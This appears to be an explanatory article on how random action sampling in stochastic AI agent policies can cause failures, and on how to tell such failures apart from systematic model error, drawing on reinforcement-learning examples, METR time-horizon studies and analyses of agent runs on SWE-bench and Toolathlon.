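# Sampling noise in stochastic policies as a cause of agent failure, and how to separate it from systematic model error

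## What does it mean for an agent to fail because of sampling?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that works on a task by taking actions and observing their results. It may move a character through a video game, bet in poker or type commands into a computer. In many agents, a trained model, usually a neural network, gives each possible action a probability, and the program draws one action at random according to those probabilities. Two attempts at the same task can therefore end differently even if the agent has not changed. An agent that usually succeeds may fail once because of an unlucky draw, while another fails because its model gives the wrong action a high probability. The two failures can look the same in a log, but they call for different remedies because trying again will often work after the first kind and rarely after the second.

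### Policies, runs and success probability

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action, given what it has seen so far. A stochastic policy assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one at random. π(a | h) usually denotes the probability of action a after history h. Poker researchers call a stochastic policy a strategy. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), a paper on measuring poker results, defines a strategy as a probability distribution over the available actions in each situation that a player can tell apart from others.

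A run is one complete attempt at a task, including every action and observation. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) writes the history after t steps as h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, …, a_t, o_t), where x is the task, a_i is the action at step i and o_i is the observation that follows it. The run ends with an outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The success probability p is the share of runs that would succeed if the agent repeated the task indefinitely. It depends on the agent, the task and the conditions of the attempt, which can include the step budget and the prompt.

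Value extends the same idea to the middle of a run. It is the expected result if the agent continues from a given point:

V(h_t) = Pr[Y = 1 | h_t, π, remaining budget]

V equals p at the start and the outcome, 1 or 0, at the end. For a coding agent with p = 0.7, V might rise to 0.9 once the agent finds the faulty function, or fall to 0.1 after it rewrites the wrong one. In games with points or money, V is the expected score instead of a probability.

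### How a language model draws an action

A language model fits this scheme if its output counts as its actions. The model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(z_a / T) / Σ_b exp(z_b / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before a draw. At T = 1 the model's probabilities stay as they are. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the likeliest tokens and higher ones spread it out. Zero stands for greedy choice: the software always takes the most probable token and draws nothing. A further setting, top-p, cuts off the tail. The software keeps the likeliest tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, discards the others and rescales what remains. (The p in that name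 is unrelated to success probability.)

Shen and colleagues ran their coding agent at temperature 0.70 and top-p 0.80. Suppose that three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at T = 1. The lower temperature changes these to about 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. The first two together exceed the 0.80 threshold, so top-p removes the third, leaving the first with a probability of 0.73 and the second with 0.27. These settings therefore prevent a mistake that would have started with the third token, but barely reduce the chance of one that starts with the second, which falls only from 0.30 to 0.27.

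An agent's action is usually a command of many tokens, and its probability is the product of the token probabilities, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss the most probable command. For example, if one first token has probability 0.6 and leads to two equally likely commands, and another has probability 0.4 and leads to only one, greedy decoding picks the first token and produces a command with probability 0.3, although the other token's command has probability 0.4.

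Users cannot always change these settings. Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Sonnet 4.5 still allowed temperature or top-p, but not both in one request. For Claude Opus 4.7, the service ignores both settings, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user posted an error message showing that the service rejected a temperature of 0.1 and accepted only the default of 1. A table in another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists an exception for GPT-5.2 when its reasoning effort is set to "none". With the restricted models, an experimenter cannot simply rerun the agent greedily and compare the results.

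Some robot policies take their randomness as an input. The software draws a block of random numbers, and the network turns it into a movement. *LoRN* (2026) examined four such policies without retraining them. Their random inputs ranged from 28 to 506,880 numbers, and every policy failed once the noise was scaled far enough from its usual magnitude.

### Why agents choose at random

An agent that learns from rewards can find out that an action is good only by trying it, so during training it must sometimes take actions that look worse than others. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand while they added random noise to its movements. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 0 to 0.4 across different copies of the agent.

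Many training methods also add an entropy bonus to the reward to keep the policy from settling too early on one action. Entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), is large when a policy spreads its probability evenly. The bonus can still affect the agent's behaviour after training. For a single decision in which action a has expected reward q(a), the policy that maximises expected reward plus β times entropy chooses a with probability proportional to exp(q(a)/β), which is never zero. With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.2, the policy still chooses the second action about 0.7% of the time.

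Language models first learn to imitate text from many authors. If seven in ten authors would continue a passage one way and three in ten another, a model that minimises its prediction error will learn probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Samples from the model therefore vary as the authors do, and some resemble the work of the less competent ones.

There are also tasks where the best available policy is random. A poker player who always bluffs or never bluffs is easy to read. Randomness can also help when there is no opponent. Suppose an agent starts in the leftmost of three cells in a corridor, with the exit beyond the right end. The left and right controls are swapped in the middle cell, and the agent cannot tell which cell it is in. If it always presses right, it moves back and forth between the first two cells forever, and if it always presses left, it stays in the first cell. If it presses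 right with a probability of about 0.59, it gets out in fewer than 12 steps on average.

### Other reasons why results differ

Sampling noise is the variation between runs of the same agent on the same task caused by drawing actions at random. Results also vary for other reasons, and evaluators can easily mistake one source of variation for another.

- The environment has chance events of its own, such as dealt cards, which poker theory treats as the moves of an additional player with fixed probabilities. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for game environments with randomness, separates events that occur whatever the agent does from changes in how the game works. Tools fail as well: when *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) simulated errors, rate limits, outages, outdated reads and truncated lists at a rate of 25% per tool call, about three quarters of the runs met at least one fault.
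- The serving software processes many users' requests together, and rounding can depend on the grouping, so identical input may give slightly different probabilities even at temperature zero.
- The grader may judge the same end state differently on two occasions, although Shen and colleagues regraded 46 of their agent's patches and found no disagreement.
- The training seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training, produces different agents from one recipe. In *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of networks that play the platform game CoinRun, two networks trained on the same number of levels completed 61.8% and 64.1% of levels that were new to them.

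The training seed changes the agent and therefore p. Randomness in the environment is harder to separate from the agent's sampling, because an ordinary estimate of p averages over both. Uesato and colleagues combine everything random in the agent and the environment into a single unobserved variable, Z. This is enough to estimate how often an agent fails, but not to tell whether the agent's sampling or the environment caused a given failure.

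### Two agents that both fail today

Suppose two agents fail the same task, one with a success probability of p = 0.9 and the other with p = 0. In ten more runs, the first will succeed about nine times and the second never will. Sampling, or some other chance event, explains why the first agent failed on this run rather than another, but it doesn't explain the second agent's failure, because that agent always fails even though its samples may differ between runs.

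*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) uses this contrast to sort the failures of language-model agents. Under its rule, some failures require a better model, while failures on tasks that the same agent sometimes solves require tighter control over how the agent carries out the task. The rule helps decide what to repair, but a mixed record shows only that some random factor affected the outcome, and that factor may have been a tool timeout rather than sampling. An agent that succeeds with probability p = 0.1 also has a mixed record, and it would be odd to call its failures accidents when it fails nine times in ten.

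Both kinds of failure are common. Shen and colleagues ran their agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems with automatic tests. The agent solved 77 tasks every time, 45 some of the time, and 28 never. Since 68% of the 1,200 runs succeeded, about 384 failed, and 224 of those were on the 28 tasks it never solved. The other 160 or so, roughly two in five failed runs, were on tasks it solved at least once. This split is approximate because eight failures in a row do not prove that p is zero.

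### Two senses in which sampling does harm

Sampling can lower an agent's average success compared with a better way of choosing actions from the same model. If π is the sampling policy, π′ is the alternative (often greedy choice), and p is the average success rate, then the average loss from sampling is p(π′) − p(π). Uesato and colleagues found that taking the most likely action at test time, instead of sampling, roughly halved the probability of a crash in a simulated racing car. The figure is rough because they mention it in passing and give no separate counts for the two settings. The median of their five driving agents, all choosing greedily, crashed about once in 1,000 episodes, which would mean something like once in 500 with sampling.

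Sampling can also make a single run turn out worse than the agent's own average, a difference measured by Y − p. For an agent with p = 0.9, a failed run is 0.9 below the average and a successful run is 0.1 above it. Over many runs these deviations cancel, since 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. This is true for every agent, so bad luck in this sense can never explain a low average.

The two quantities can even point in opposite directions. Consider a task that turns on one decision between a right action, which always leads to success, and a wrong one, which always leads to failure:

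| Probability of the right action | Success when sampling | Success with greedy choice | Average cost of sampling | Shortfall of a failed run against the agent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, a failed run was unlucky by the agent's own standard, but the agent succeeds only because of sampling. If someone blames the failure on sampling and switches to greedy choice, the agent will fail every time.

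### Luck against which reference?

The main difficulty is conceptual, because the probability of the bad action is itself a product of training. Suppose an agent that tidies up files assigns a probability of 0.1 to a command that deletes the wrong folder, and one day it samples that command. This is bad luck relative to the agent's own average, since the folder survives nine times in ten. But a better model might have assigned the command a probability of 0.001, and relative to that model the failure is largely a defect. Whether such leftover probability counts as a model error is disputed. A claim that an agent failed through bad luck therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies what the agent is being compared with.

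Researchers have labelled an agent's own random draws in opposite ways. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, divide the result of a run into the effect of the agent's actions, which they call skill, and the effect of the environment, which they call luck. A random draw by the agent therefore counts as skill, even when it goes badly. *AIVAT* (2016), a method for evaluating poker players, treats the players' own random decisions as noise and corrects for them as well as for the cards. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) contrasts AIVAT with an earlier method, MIVAT, which corrects for chance events alone. If a player bluffs one time in five and loses a large pot when the opponent calls, that bluff is part of the player's skill for Pan and Schölkopf and part of the noise under AIVAT. The labels differ because Pan and Schölkopf want to know which actions deserve credit, so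 that an agent can learn from them, whereas AIVAT estimates how good a whole strategy is, which doesn't depend on any single draw.

Shen and colleagues describe value as "relative to the policy and the budget by design". It can be used to locate where this particular agent lost the task, though another agent might have recovered from the same position.

Individual failures seldom have a single cause. The main CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* fails about one level in 200. The researchers went through some of these failures step by step and often traced them to the network's lack of memory. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a circular saw, the agent drifted too far to the right in mid-air, and the saw came back into view too late. Unlucky draws were also commonly "partly responsible", but the researchers chose their examples by hand and give no count, so we can't tell how much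 of the failure rate came from sampling. The two causes can combine, as in the saw example, where a network that remembered the saw would probably have been much less likely to sample the fatal movement.

If the agent's own average is the reference, systematic error is the shortfall that remains after averaging its results over its random draws. The file-tidying agent then has both problems. Its runs vary, which is sampling noise, and its average success is 0.9 instead of 1 if nothing else can go wrong. The missing 0.1 counts as systematic error, even though the agent deletes the folder only on an unlucky draw.

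## How can random actions make a competent agent fail?

The file-tidying agent faced one dangerous choice, but most tasks contain many. Even if the agent's preferred action is right every time, a small chance of sampling a bad action at each choice can add up to a large chance of failure.

### Walking along a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a standard example, set on a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and must reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and each move scores −1. A move into the cliff instead scores −100 and returns the agent to the start, and the attempt continues until it reaches the goal. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves, so it scores −13 if nothing goes wrong. A detour along the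 top row takes 17 moves and scores −17.

The agent explores at a rate of ε = 0.1. Nine times in ten it takes the action it currently rates best, and otherwise it picks one of the four actions at random. The random draw can also pick the top-rated action, so that action has a total probability of 0.925 and each of the other three has 0.025.

Sutton and Barto compare two learning methods, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total score that will follow if the agent takes action a in cell s, and after each move both shift the estimate towards a target. If r is the reward and s′ the next cell, the targets are:

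- Q-learning: r + the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′
- Sarsa: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually draws in s′

Q-learning's estimates, unlike Sarsa's, leave out future slips because its target assumes the agent takes the best action from the next cell onwards. As a result, Q-learning learns to follow the edge, while Sarsa learns to follow the top row. Although Q-learning finds the shorter route, its score per attempt settles at roughly −50 in the textbook's plot, compared with roughly −25 for Sarsa.

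Simple arithmetic explains most of the gap. A slip can send the agent over the edge from 11 cells: the start, if it slips right, and the ten cells above the cliff, if it slips down. The chance of at least one fall on a crossing is therefore 1 − 0.975^11, or about 24%. Slips upwards or backwards keep the agent beside the cliff for longer and raise this to about 26%. The agent therefore falls 0.35 times per attempt on average, which lowers its score by 35 points, and with the extra moves its expected score is about −52. On the top row a single slip is harmless except at the start, so the chance of a fall is only about 3% and the expected score is about −22. The row in between would be slightly better, at about −21, because it saves two moves and the agent has to slip twice before it falls.

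How far to stay from the edge depends on how often the agent slips. The route along the edge is four moves shorter than the top row but has ten more exposed cells. In each of these, the agent falls with probability ε/4 and loses 100 points, so the total expected loss is 250ε points. The edge is therefore the better route only if ε is below about 0.016. Without slips, the order reverses, with Q-learning's agent scoring −13 and Sarsa's −17. The average loss from sampling, as defined earlier, is about 39 points for Q-learning's agent and 5 for Sarsa's. Q-learning's estimates are correct for an agent that always takes the best action, but the agent on the grid sometimes moves at random. Sutton and Barto add that both methods would end up on the edge if ε gradually fell to zero.

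### How small errors accumulate

The calculation for the cliff is a case of a general formula. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent makes a mistake with probability e at each step, that mistakes are independent, and that any one of them ruins the run. Then

Pr[success] = (1 − e)^n ≈ exp(−ne)

With a per-step error rate of e = 0.01 and n = 100 steps, the agent succeeds in 37% of runs. To succeed in 90% of runs, it would need an error rate of about 0.001.

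On the cliff a slip is final, because the agent has already fallen by the time it can react. A coding agent that mistypes a command usually sees an error message and can try again. If the agent repairs a share ρ of its mistakes before they do any damage, the formula becomes

Pr[success] = (1 − e(1 − ρ))^n

If the agent repairs nine in ten of its mistakes (ρ = 0.9), success rises from 37% to about 90% with the same e and n as before, which is the same gain as making a tenth as many mistakes. The formula is optimistic because repairs use up steps, and an agent with a step limit can run out of them. The agent also has to notice the mistake, and an unnoticed one can make further mistakes more likely, as when an agent drifts off course over a series of tool calls.

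The formula also doesn't distinguish sampling noise from systematic error. Suppose two agents each attempt many different 100-step tasks. The first agent's preferred action is always right, but at each step it has a 1% chance of sampling a wrong one. The second never samples a wrong action by accident, but each step has a 1% chance of being one it always gets wrong. Both succeed in 37% of their attempts, but the first has p = 0.37 on every task, while the second always solves 37% of the tasks and never solves the rest. A plot of success against task length looks the same for both, so only repeated runs on the same task can distinguish them.

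### Accumulated errors inside a language model

Long calculations are a convenient way to test how errors accumulate in language models, because each has one right answer and the experimenter can set its length. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave eight such tasks to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The tasks included reversing a list, adding and multiplying long numbers, and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Raju and Netrapalli usually took 200 samples per model at each length, and used about 200,000 different prompts in all.

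These models are transformers, networks that process each token by forming a weighted average over the tokens before it, a step known as attention. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that the weights are slightly off, so that irrelevant tokens leak into the average. Over a long input the leaks add up, and once the total error crosses a threshold the model produces a wrong token. They treat the largest error in an output as a random vector with q components, which varies from input to input and whose typical size grows in proportion to the length c. The accuracy a is then the probability that this vector stays below the threshold:

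a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, an integral from zero to infinity, and γ is the same integral with its second argument as the upper limit. The parameter r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong.

Raju and Netrapalli report that the simpler formula (1 − e)^n fits their data poorly. The difference in shape is large. For the Tower of Hanoi, their fit to Gemini 2.5 Pro gives r = 0.000075 and q = 3.0. The table compares the accuracies that follow from these values with those from a constant error rate per move, set so that the two agree at 100 moves:

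| Number of moves | Accuracy with the threshold formula | Accuracy with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% | 86% |
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 20% | 55% |

With a threshold, the model makes almost no mistakes on short sequences and then gets worse quickly. Shojaee and colleagues saw a similar drop on the Tower of Hanoi and suggested in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that the models' reasoning collapses beyond a certain complexity. Raju and Netrapalli gave the models an explicit rule for finding each move, which left little to reason out, but accuracy still dropped. They conclude instead that small random errors had accumulated.

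The good fit is only modest evidence for the mechanism Raju and Netrapalli propose, because the formula has two parameters fitted separately for each combination of task and model, and a version with uncorrelated leaks fits about equally well. An experiment with multiplication is more persuasive. They told Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the numbers as polynomials, which labeled each digit with its place. Labels should help if the errors come from attending to the wrong digits, and with them Flash did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the ordinary prompt. But the formula failed completely for Pro on plain addition and worked again only when the prompt prescribed a particular algorithm. They suspect that Pro switches between methods for numbers of different lengths, which would be a systematic fault.

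The randomness in this theory refers to differences between inputs, not sampling noise. For a given input the error is fixed, and Raju and Netrapalli state that temperature plays no role in their analysis. If the model reverses a list incorrectly once, it should therefore tend to fail on that list again, unless the error is so close to the threshold that token sampling can decide the outcome. Their data don't show how common such close cases are, because they varied the prompts instead of repeating them. Some errors clearly do differ between samples, since other researchers have completed a Tower of Hanoi of over a million steps by taking a vote among a model's samples at each step.

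### Do agents have a half-life?

Nobody can count the steps of a real programming task in advance, so researchers use time instead. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimates how long skilled people need for each task in a collection drawn mostly from software work. An agent's 50% horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success probability then declines like the remaining share of a radioactive substance:

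S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50, the 50% horizon, acts as a half-life, so doubling a task's length squares the agent's success probability. The 80% horizon should then be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon for every agent, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it.

Ord derives the constant failure rate by assuming that a task consists of many subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. He takes the fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that tasks have this structure and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The inference about recovery is weak, because an agent that repairs a fixed share of its mistakes also has a constant failure rate. In the formula with ρ, such recovery lengthens the half-life but doesn't change the shape of the curve.

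His prediction about the horizons is easier to check. He had a ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he considered close enough given the noise, although *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, puts 80% horizons in general at about a fifth of 50% horizons. Later models are further from the prediction:

| Model and task collection | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
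|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, enlarged | 5 h 20 min | 42 min | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 0.10 |

*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR's announcement, gives an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, whereas a constant failure rate would have predicted about 93. For the enlarged task collection, *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives a 50% horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. The 80% horizon of 42 minutes comes from an online discussion in which a METR contributor was fairly but not entirely sure that the figure belonged to this model. The Blockchain.News article *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* puts the 80% horizon of the newer Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. If its 50% horizon is at least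 16 hours, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is at most 0.19, but METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

The horizons themselves are uncertain. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5's first 50% horizon. It also explains that the 80% horizon isn't an independent measurement. METR fits one S-shaped curve to all of a model's results:

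Pr[success] = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is (1/4)^(1/β), so it depends only on β. An improvement on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon by flattening the curve.

A few failures on very easy tasks have the same effect, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows with Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours, so the ratio rose from 0.10 to more than 0.2. Errors in the estimated task lengths also flatten the curve. METR's rough correction for them gives Opus 4.6 a ratio between about 0.17 and 0.23, depending on the curve and on whether the fit includes publicly available tasks. METR stresses that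 this correction is uncertain, but all of these values are still below 0.32.

Hamilton (2026) tested the constant rate more directly by fitting a curve in which the rate can change:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^κ)

λ sets the overall failure rate, and κ determines how it changes with length. If κ = 1 the rate is constant, and if κ is below 1 it falls as tasks get longer. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the result and gave up the constant rate. With κ = 0.6, which he considers typical of agents, the ratio of the horizons would be 0.15. Ord had expected an unusually low κ for Claude Opus 4.5 because of the gap between its horizons, and was puzzled when the estimate turned out to be ordinary. The puzzle shrinks with the newer measurements, since their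 ratio of 0.13 corresponds to a κ of about 0.56.

Hamilton's curve fits about as well as METR's, and the two differ mainly where data are sparse. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as METR's. So the data cannot yet show how long a task can be if the agent has to succeed 99 times in 100.

### Why the failure rate seems to fall

A κ below 1 implies a falling failure rate, but it doesn't necessarily mean that an agent that has survived the first hour of a run is less likely to fail in the second. The fits use whether each attempt succeeded and how long the task takes a person, but not when a run went wrong. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the fitted rate can fall even if nothing changes during a run. Hamilton interprets κ as describing individual runs, and suggests that people, with a κ of 0.37, are better than agents at correcting their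 errors.

Ord described this effect in his first paper. Suppose 60% of tasks at every length are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 18 hours, and 40% are hard, with a half-life of 27 minutes. The failure rate is constant on each task. Averaged over all tasks, the agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 45 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, nearly the same as METR's first figures for Opus 4.5. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so almost all of its successes beyond an hour or two are on easy tasks, and the average failure rate falls. The proportions and half-lives are invented to match METR's figures, and other mixtures would fit as well. The same effect could explain the low κ for people, because METR's human results pool individuals of different ability.

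*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's data, estimates that tasks of similar length vary widely in difficulty. For a task of average difficulty for its length, the 80% horizon of the latest model in the comparison was about 110 minutes. For a task picked at random, it was about 5 minutes, because hard tasks lower the average success rate. METR contributors objected that their own curve already reflects the mixture of tasks, yet gives 42 minutes, and one of them suspected that the reanalysis had counted errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The size of the effect is disputed, but 110 minutes is 0.34 times METR's 50% horizon for Opus 4.5, if that is the model in question, which is close to what a constant failure rate predicts. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different fits.

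Repeated runs give the most direct evidence of differences between tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute carried the same independent risk of failure on every task, the success probability p would lie between 0.40 and 0.63 for these tasks. Six runs of the same task, the number that METR now launches, would all agree less than 7% of the time. In METR's data, runs agreed on about two thirds of the tasks. A 50% success rate at this length is thus largely an average over tasks that GPT-5 can reliably do and tasks that it cannot, and chance within a run mainly affects the remaining third.

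## How does a random difference grow into a failed run?

The formula (1 − e)^n assumes independent steps, but in a language-model agent every sampled token and every observation enters the history h and changes all later probabilities π(a | h). Two runs of the same task start with the same probabilities, but once they differ by a single token, their later probabilities differ too, and the agent may open a different file in one run and draw different conclusions from it.

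### How soon two runs part

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured when this happens. They ran three language models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times per task in each configuration, with two agent programs that keep the whole history in the model's input. If t_k^i is the k-th token of run i, counting tool outputs as well as the model's own text, then runs i and j part at

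τ(i, j) = min{k : t_k^i ≠ t_k^j}

With the simpler agent program, the median point at which runs first diverged was the fifth token after the prompt for DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1, and the ninth for Qwen3-32B at temperature 0.6. At temperature zero, the medians rose only to 56 and 32, because small numerical differences in the serving software could still change a token. Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their length.

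Such early splits are almost unavoidable. If two runs have an 87% chance of agreeing on each token, half of all pairs will diverge within five tokens, and even with 99.9% agreement, half will diverge within about 700. Most splits must also be harmless, because Devstral-2, the third model, would solve about 49% of the tasks in five out of five runs even though its runs also diverge early.

Some pairs do end differently. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature zero shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and later inserted the method in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. Bjarnason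 and colleagues trace the failure back to token 94, but one pair of runs can't establish that. Many other differences followed the first one, and the misplaced method may have been an unrelated error. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from each of the two wordings and comparing the success rates.

### Straying from the usual tools

*Capable but Unreliable* looks for differences that affect the outcome by comparing the tools a model uses in its successful and failed runs on the same task. Differences in model skill or task difficulty therefore can't explain the result. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in software such as Gmail, Notion and Kubernetes. The tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average, and 22 models attempted each task three times. The comparison was possible for 488 combinations of model and task that had both successful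 and failed runs.

For each task j, the consensus tool set C_j contains the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs. To prevent a model from setting its own standard, the study leaves out runs by all models of the same family. If T is the set of tools in a run, its overlap with the consensus is the Jaccard similarity

A = |T ∩ C_j| / |T ∪ C_j|

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Missing tools and superfluous tools both lower the overlap, while repeated calls and the order of calls make no difference.

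In one task, the agent had to create a GitHub milestone from structured data. The consensus set had three tools, one to fetch JSON data, one to write a file and one to declare the task done. GLM-4.6 succeeded in six steps on one run. On another, it made the same first five choices but fetched a web page at the sixth step, then made 32 more calls outside the set and never wrote the file. A run that used only the JSON and web-page tools would have an overlap of 1/4 with the consensus set, because the two sets share one tool out of four in total.

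Overlap averaged 0.060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.077). In the study's regression, a difference of this size is associated with a 5.3-percentage-point difference in the chance of success. This is only a tendency, because successful runs had the higher overlap in 60% of the comparisons.

The study also measured the gap at five points during the runs, using a slightly smaller sample without runs of fewer than four tool calls. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if there were no real difference:

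| Share of the run completed | Gap in overlap | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 | 0.74 |
| 25% | 0.011 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.012 | 0.09 |
| 75% | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 100% | 0.039 | below 0.0001 |

*Capable but Unreliable* goes beyond its figures when it infers that agents drift gradually from the consensus and that a single early mistake does not decide the outcome. The confidence interval at the halfway point reaches 0.026, two thirds of the final gap, so a real difference may already have existed by then. The estimates at 50% and 75% are almost equal, though only the second is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. GLM-4.6's failed run also looks much more like the result of a single mistake, at the sixth of nearly 40 steps, than of gradual drift.

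### Early in the text, late in the tools

Runs diverge within a few tokens, but their tools show no clear gap until much later. This is because first-token divergence counts any difference, including two phrasings of the same plan, whereas a tool set leaves out both the wording and the details of each call. The two Django runs used the same search command in the same tool, one on a file and the other on a directory, so their tool sets did not differ at that point.

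The gap in overlap is also a signed average, so it stays at zero if successful and failed runs use different tools but neither group is closer to the consensus. Early differences like this were common in Toolathlon. In 222 of the combinations with mixed outcomes, the three runs did not all start with the same tool. Runs that began with the less common choice succeeded 51.3% of the time, which is not detectably different from one half. An early split can therefore occur, and even decide the outcome later, without showing up in the average gap.

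### Detours that follow detours

The study examined 35,045 pairs of consecutive tool calls to find out whether one detour leads to another. After a call outside the consensus set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to also be outside it, compared with a baseline of 18.1%. The estimate uses variation within each run, so it doesn't merely reflect that some runs stray more than others.

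*Capable but Unreliable* calls this drift self-reinforcing, but such calls would cluster even if none of them caused the next. For example, an agent that looks something up in a browser needs several browser calls in a row. The clustering was nearly as strong in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so most of it doesn't indicate that a run is failing.

A 22.7-point effect would not grow by itself either. If each call depended only on the one before, a single detour would raise the chance of another by about 5 points (0.227²) on the second call after it and by about 1 point on the third. A detour can affect the rest of the run only if it leaves something more lasting, such as misleading text in the history or a wrong entry in a database.

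### Cause or symptom?

*Capable but Unreliable* bases its causal claim on the randomness of sampling. The random numbers behind a run don't depend on whether the run will succeed, so the study treats differences between runs of the same model on the same task as if they were randomly assigned. This is reasonable for the random numbers but not for the overlap, because an unlucky draw that makes the agent misread a date may both ruin the result and lead it to call the wrong tools. Overlap and failure would then be correlated even though neither caused the other.

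Low overlap may be a consequence of failure. Two of the three consensus tools in the GitHub task write the result and mark the work as finished, and an agent that gets stuck earlier never calls them. More than half of the final gap appears in the last quarter of the run, which fits this explanation. This may also be why the final gap is 0.039 in the smaller sample instead of 0.060, since runs that stop after two or three calls have little overlap and presumably tend to fail.

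A tool timeout could also both lower the overlap and cause the failure, because the agent has to try other tools. The study only assumes that there are no such hidden differences in the environment.

The author's robustness checks address other objections. The gap was 0.082 when the consensus set included every model's runs, and 0.067 when it left out only the model under test. It fell to 0.036 without tools whose names reveal the subject of the task. It was 0.050 without the most influential task, and between 0.055 and 0.062 when the consensus threshold varied from 40% to 70%. The gap therefore does not depend on one particular definition. Adjusting for run length, which left a gap of 0.053, comes closest to addressing unfinished work, but a long run may still never reach the last tools, as happened with GLM-4.6. The author concedes that some unobserved factor could raise both overlap and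 success. An experiment could address this by copying runs at the 75% mark, steering one copy back towards the consensus tools and leaving the other alone.

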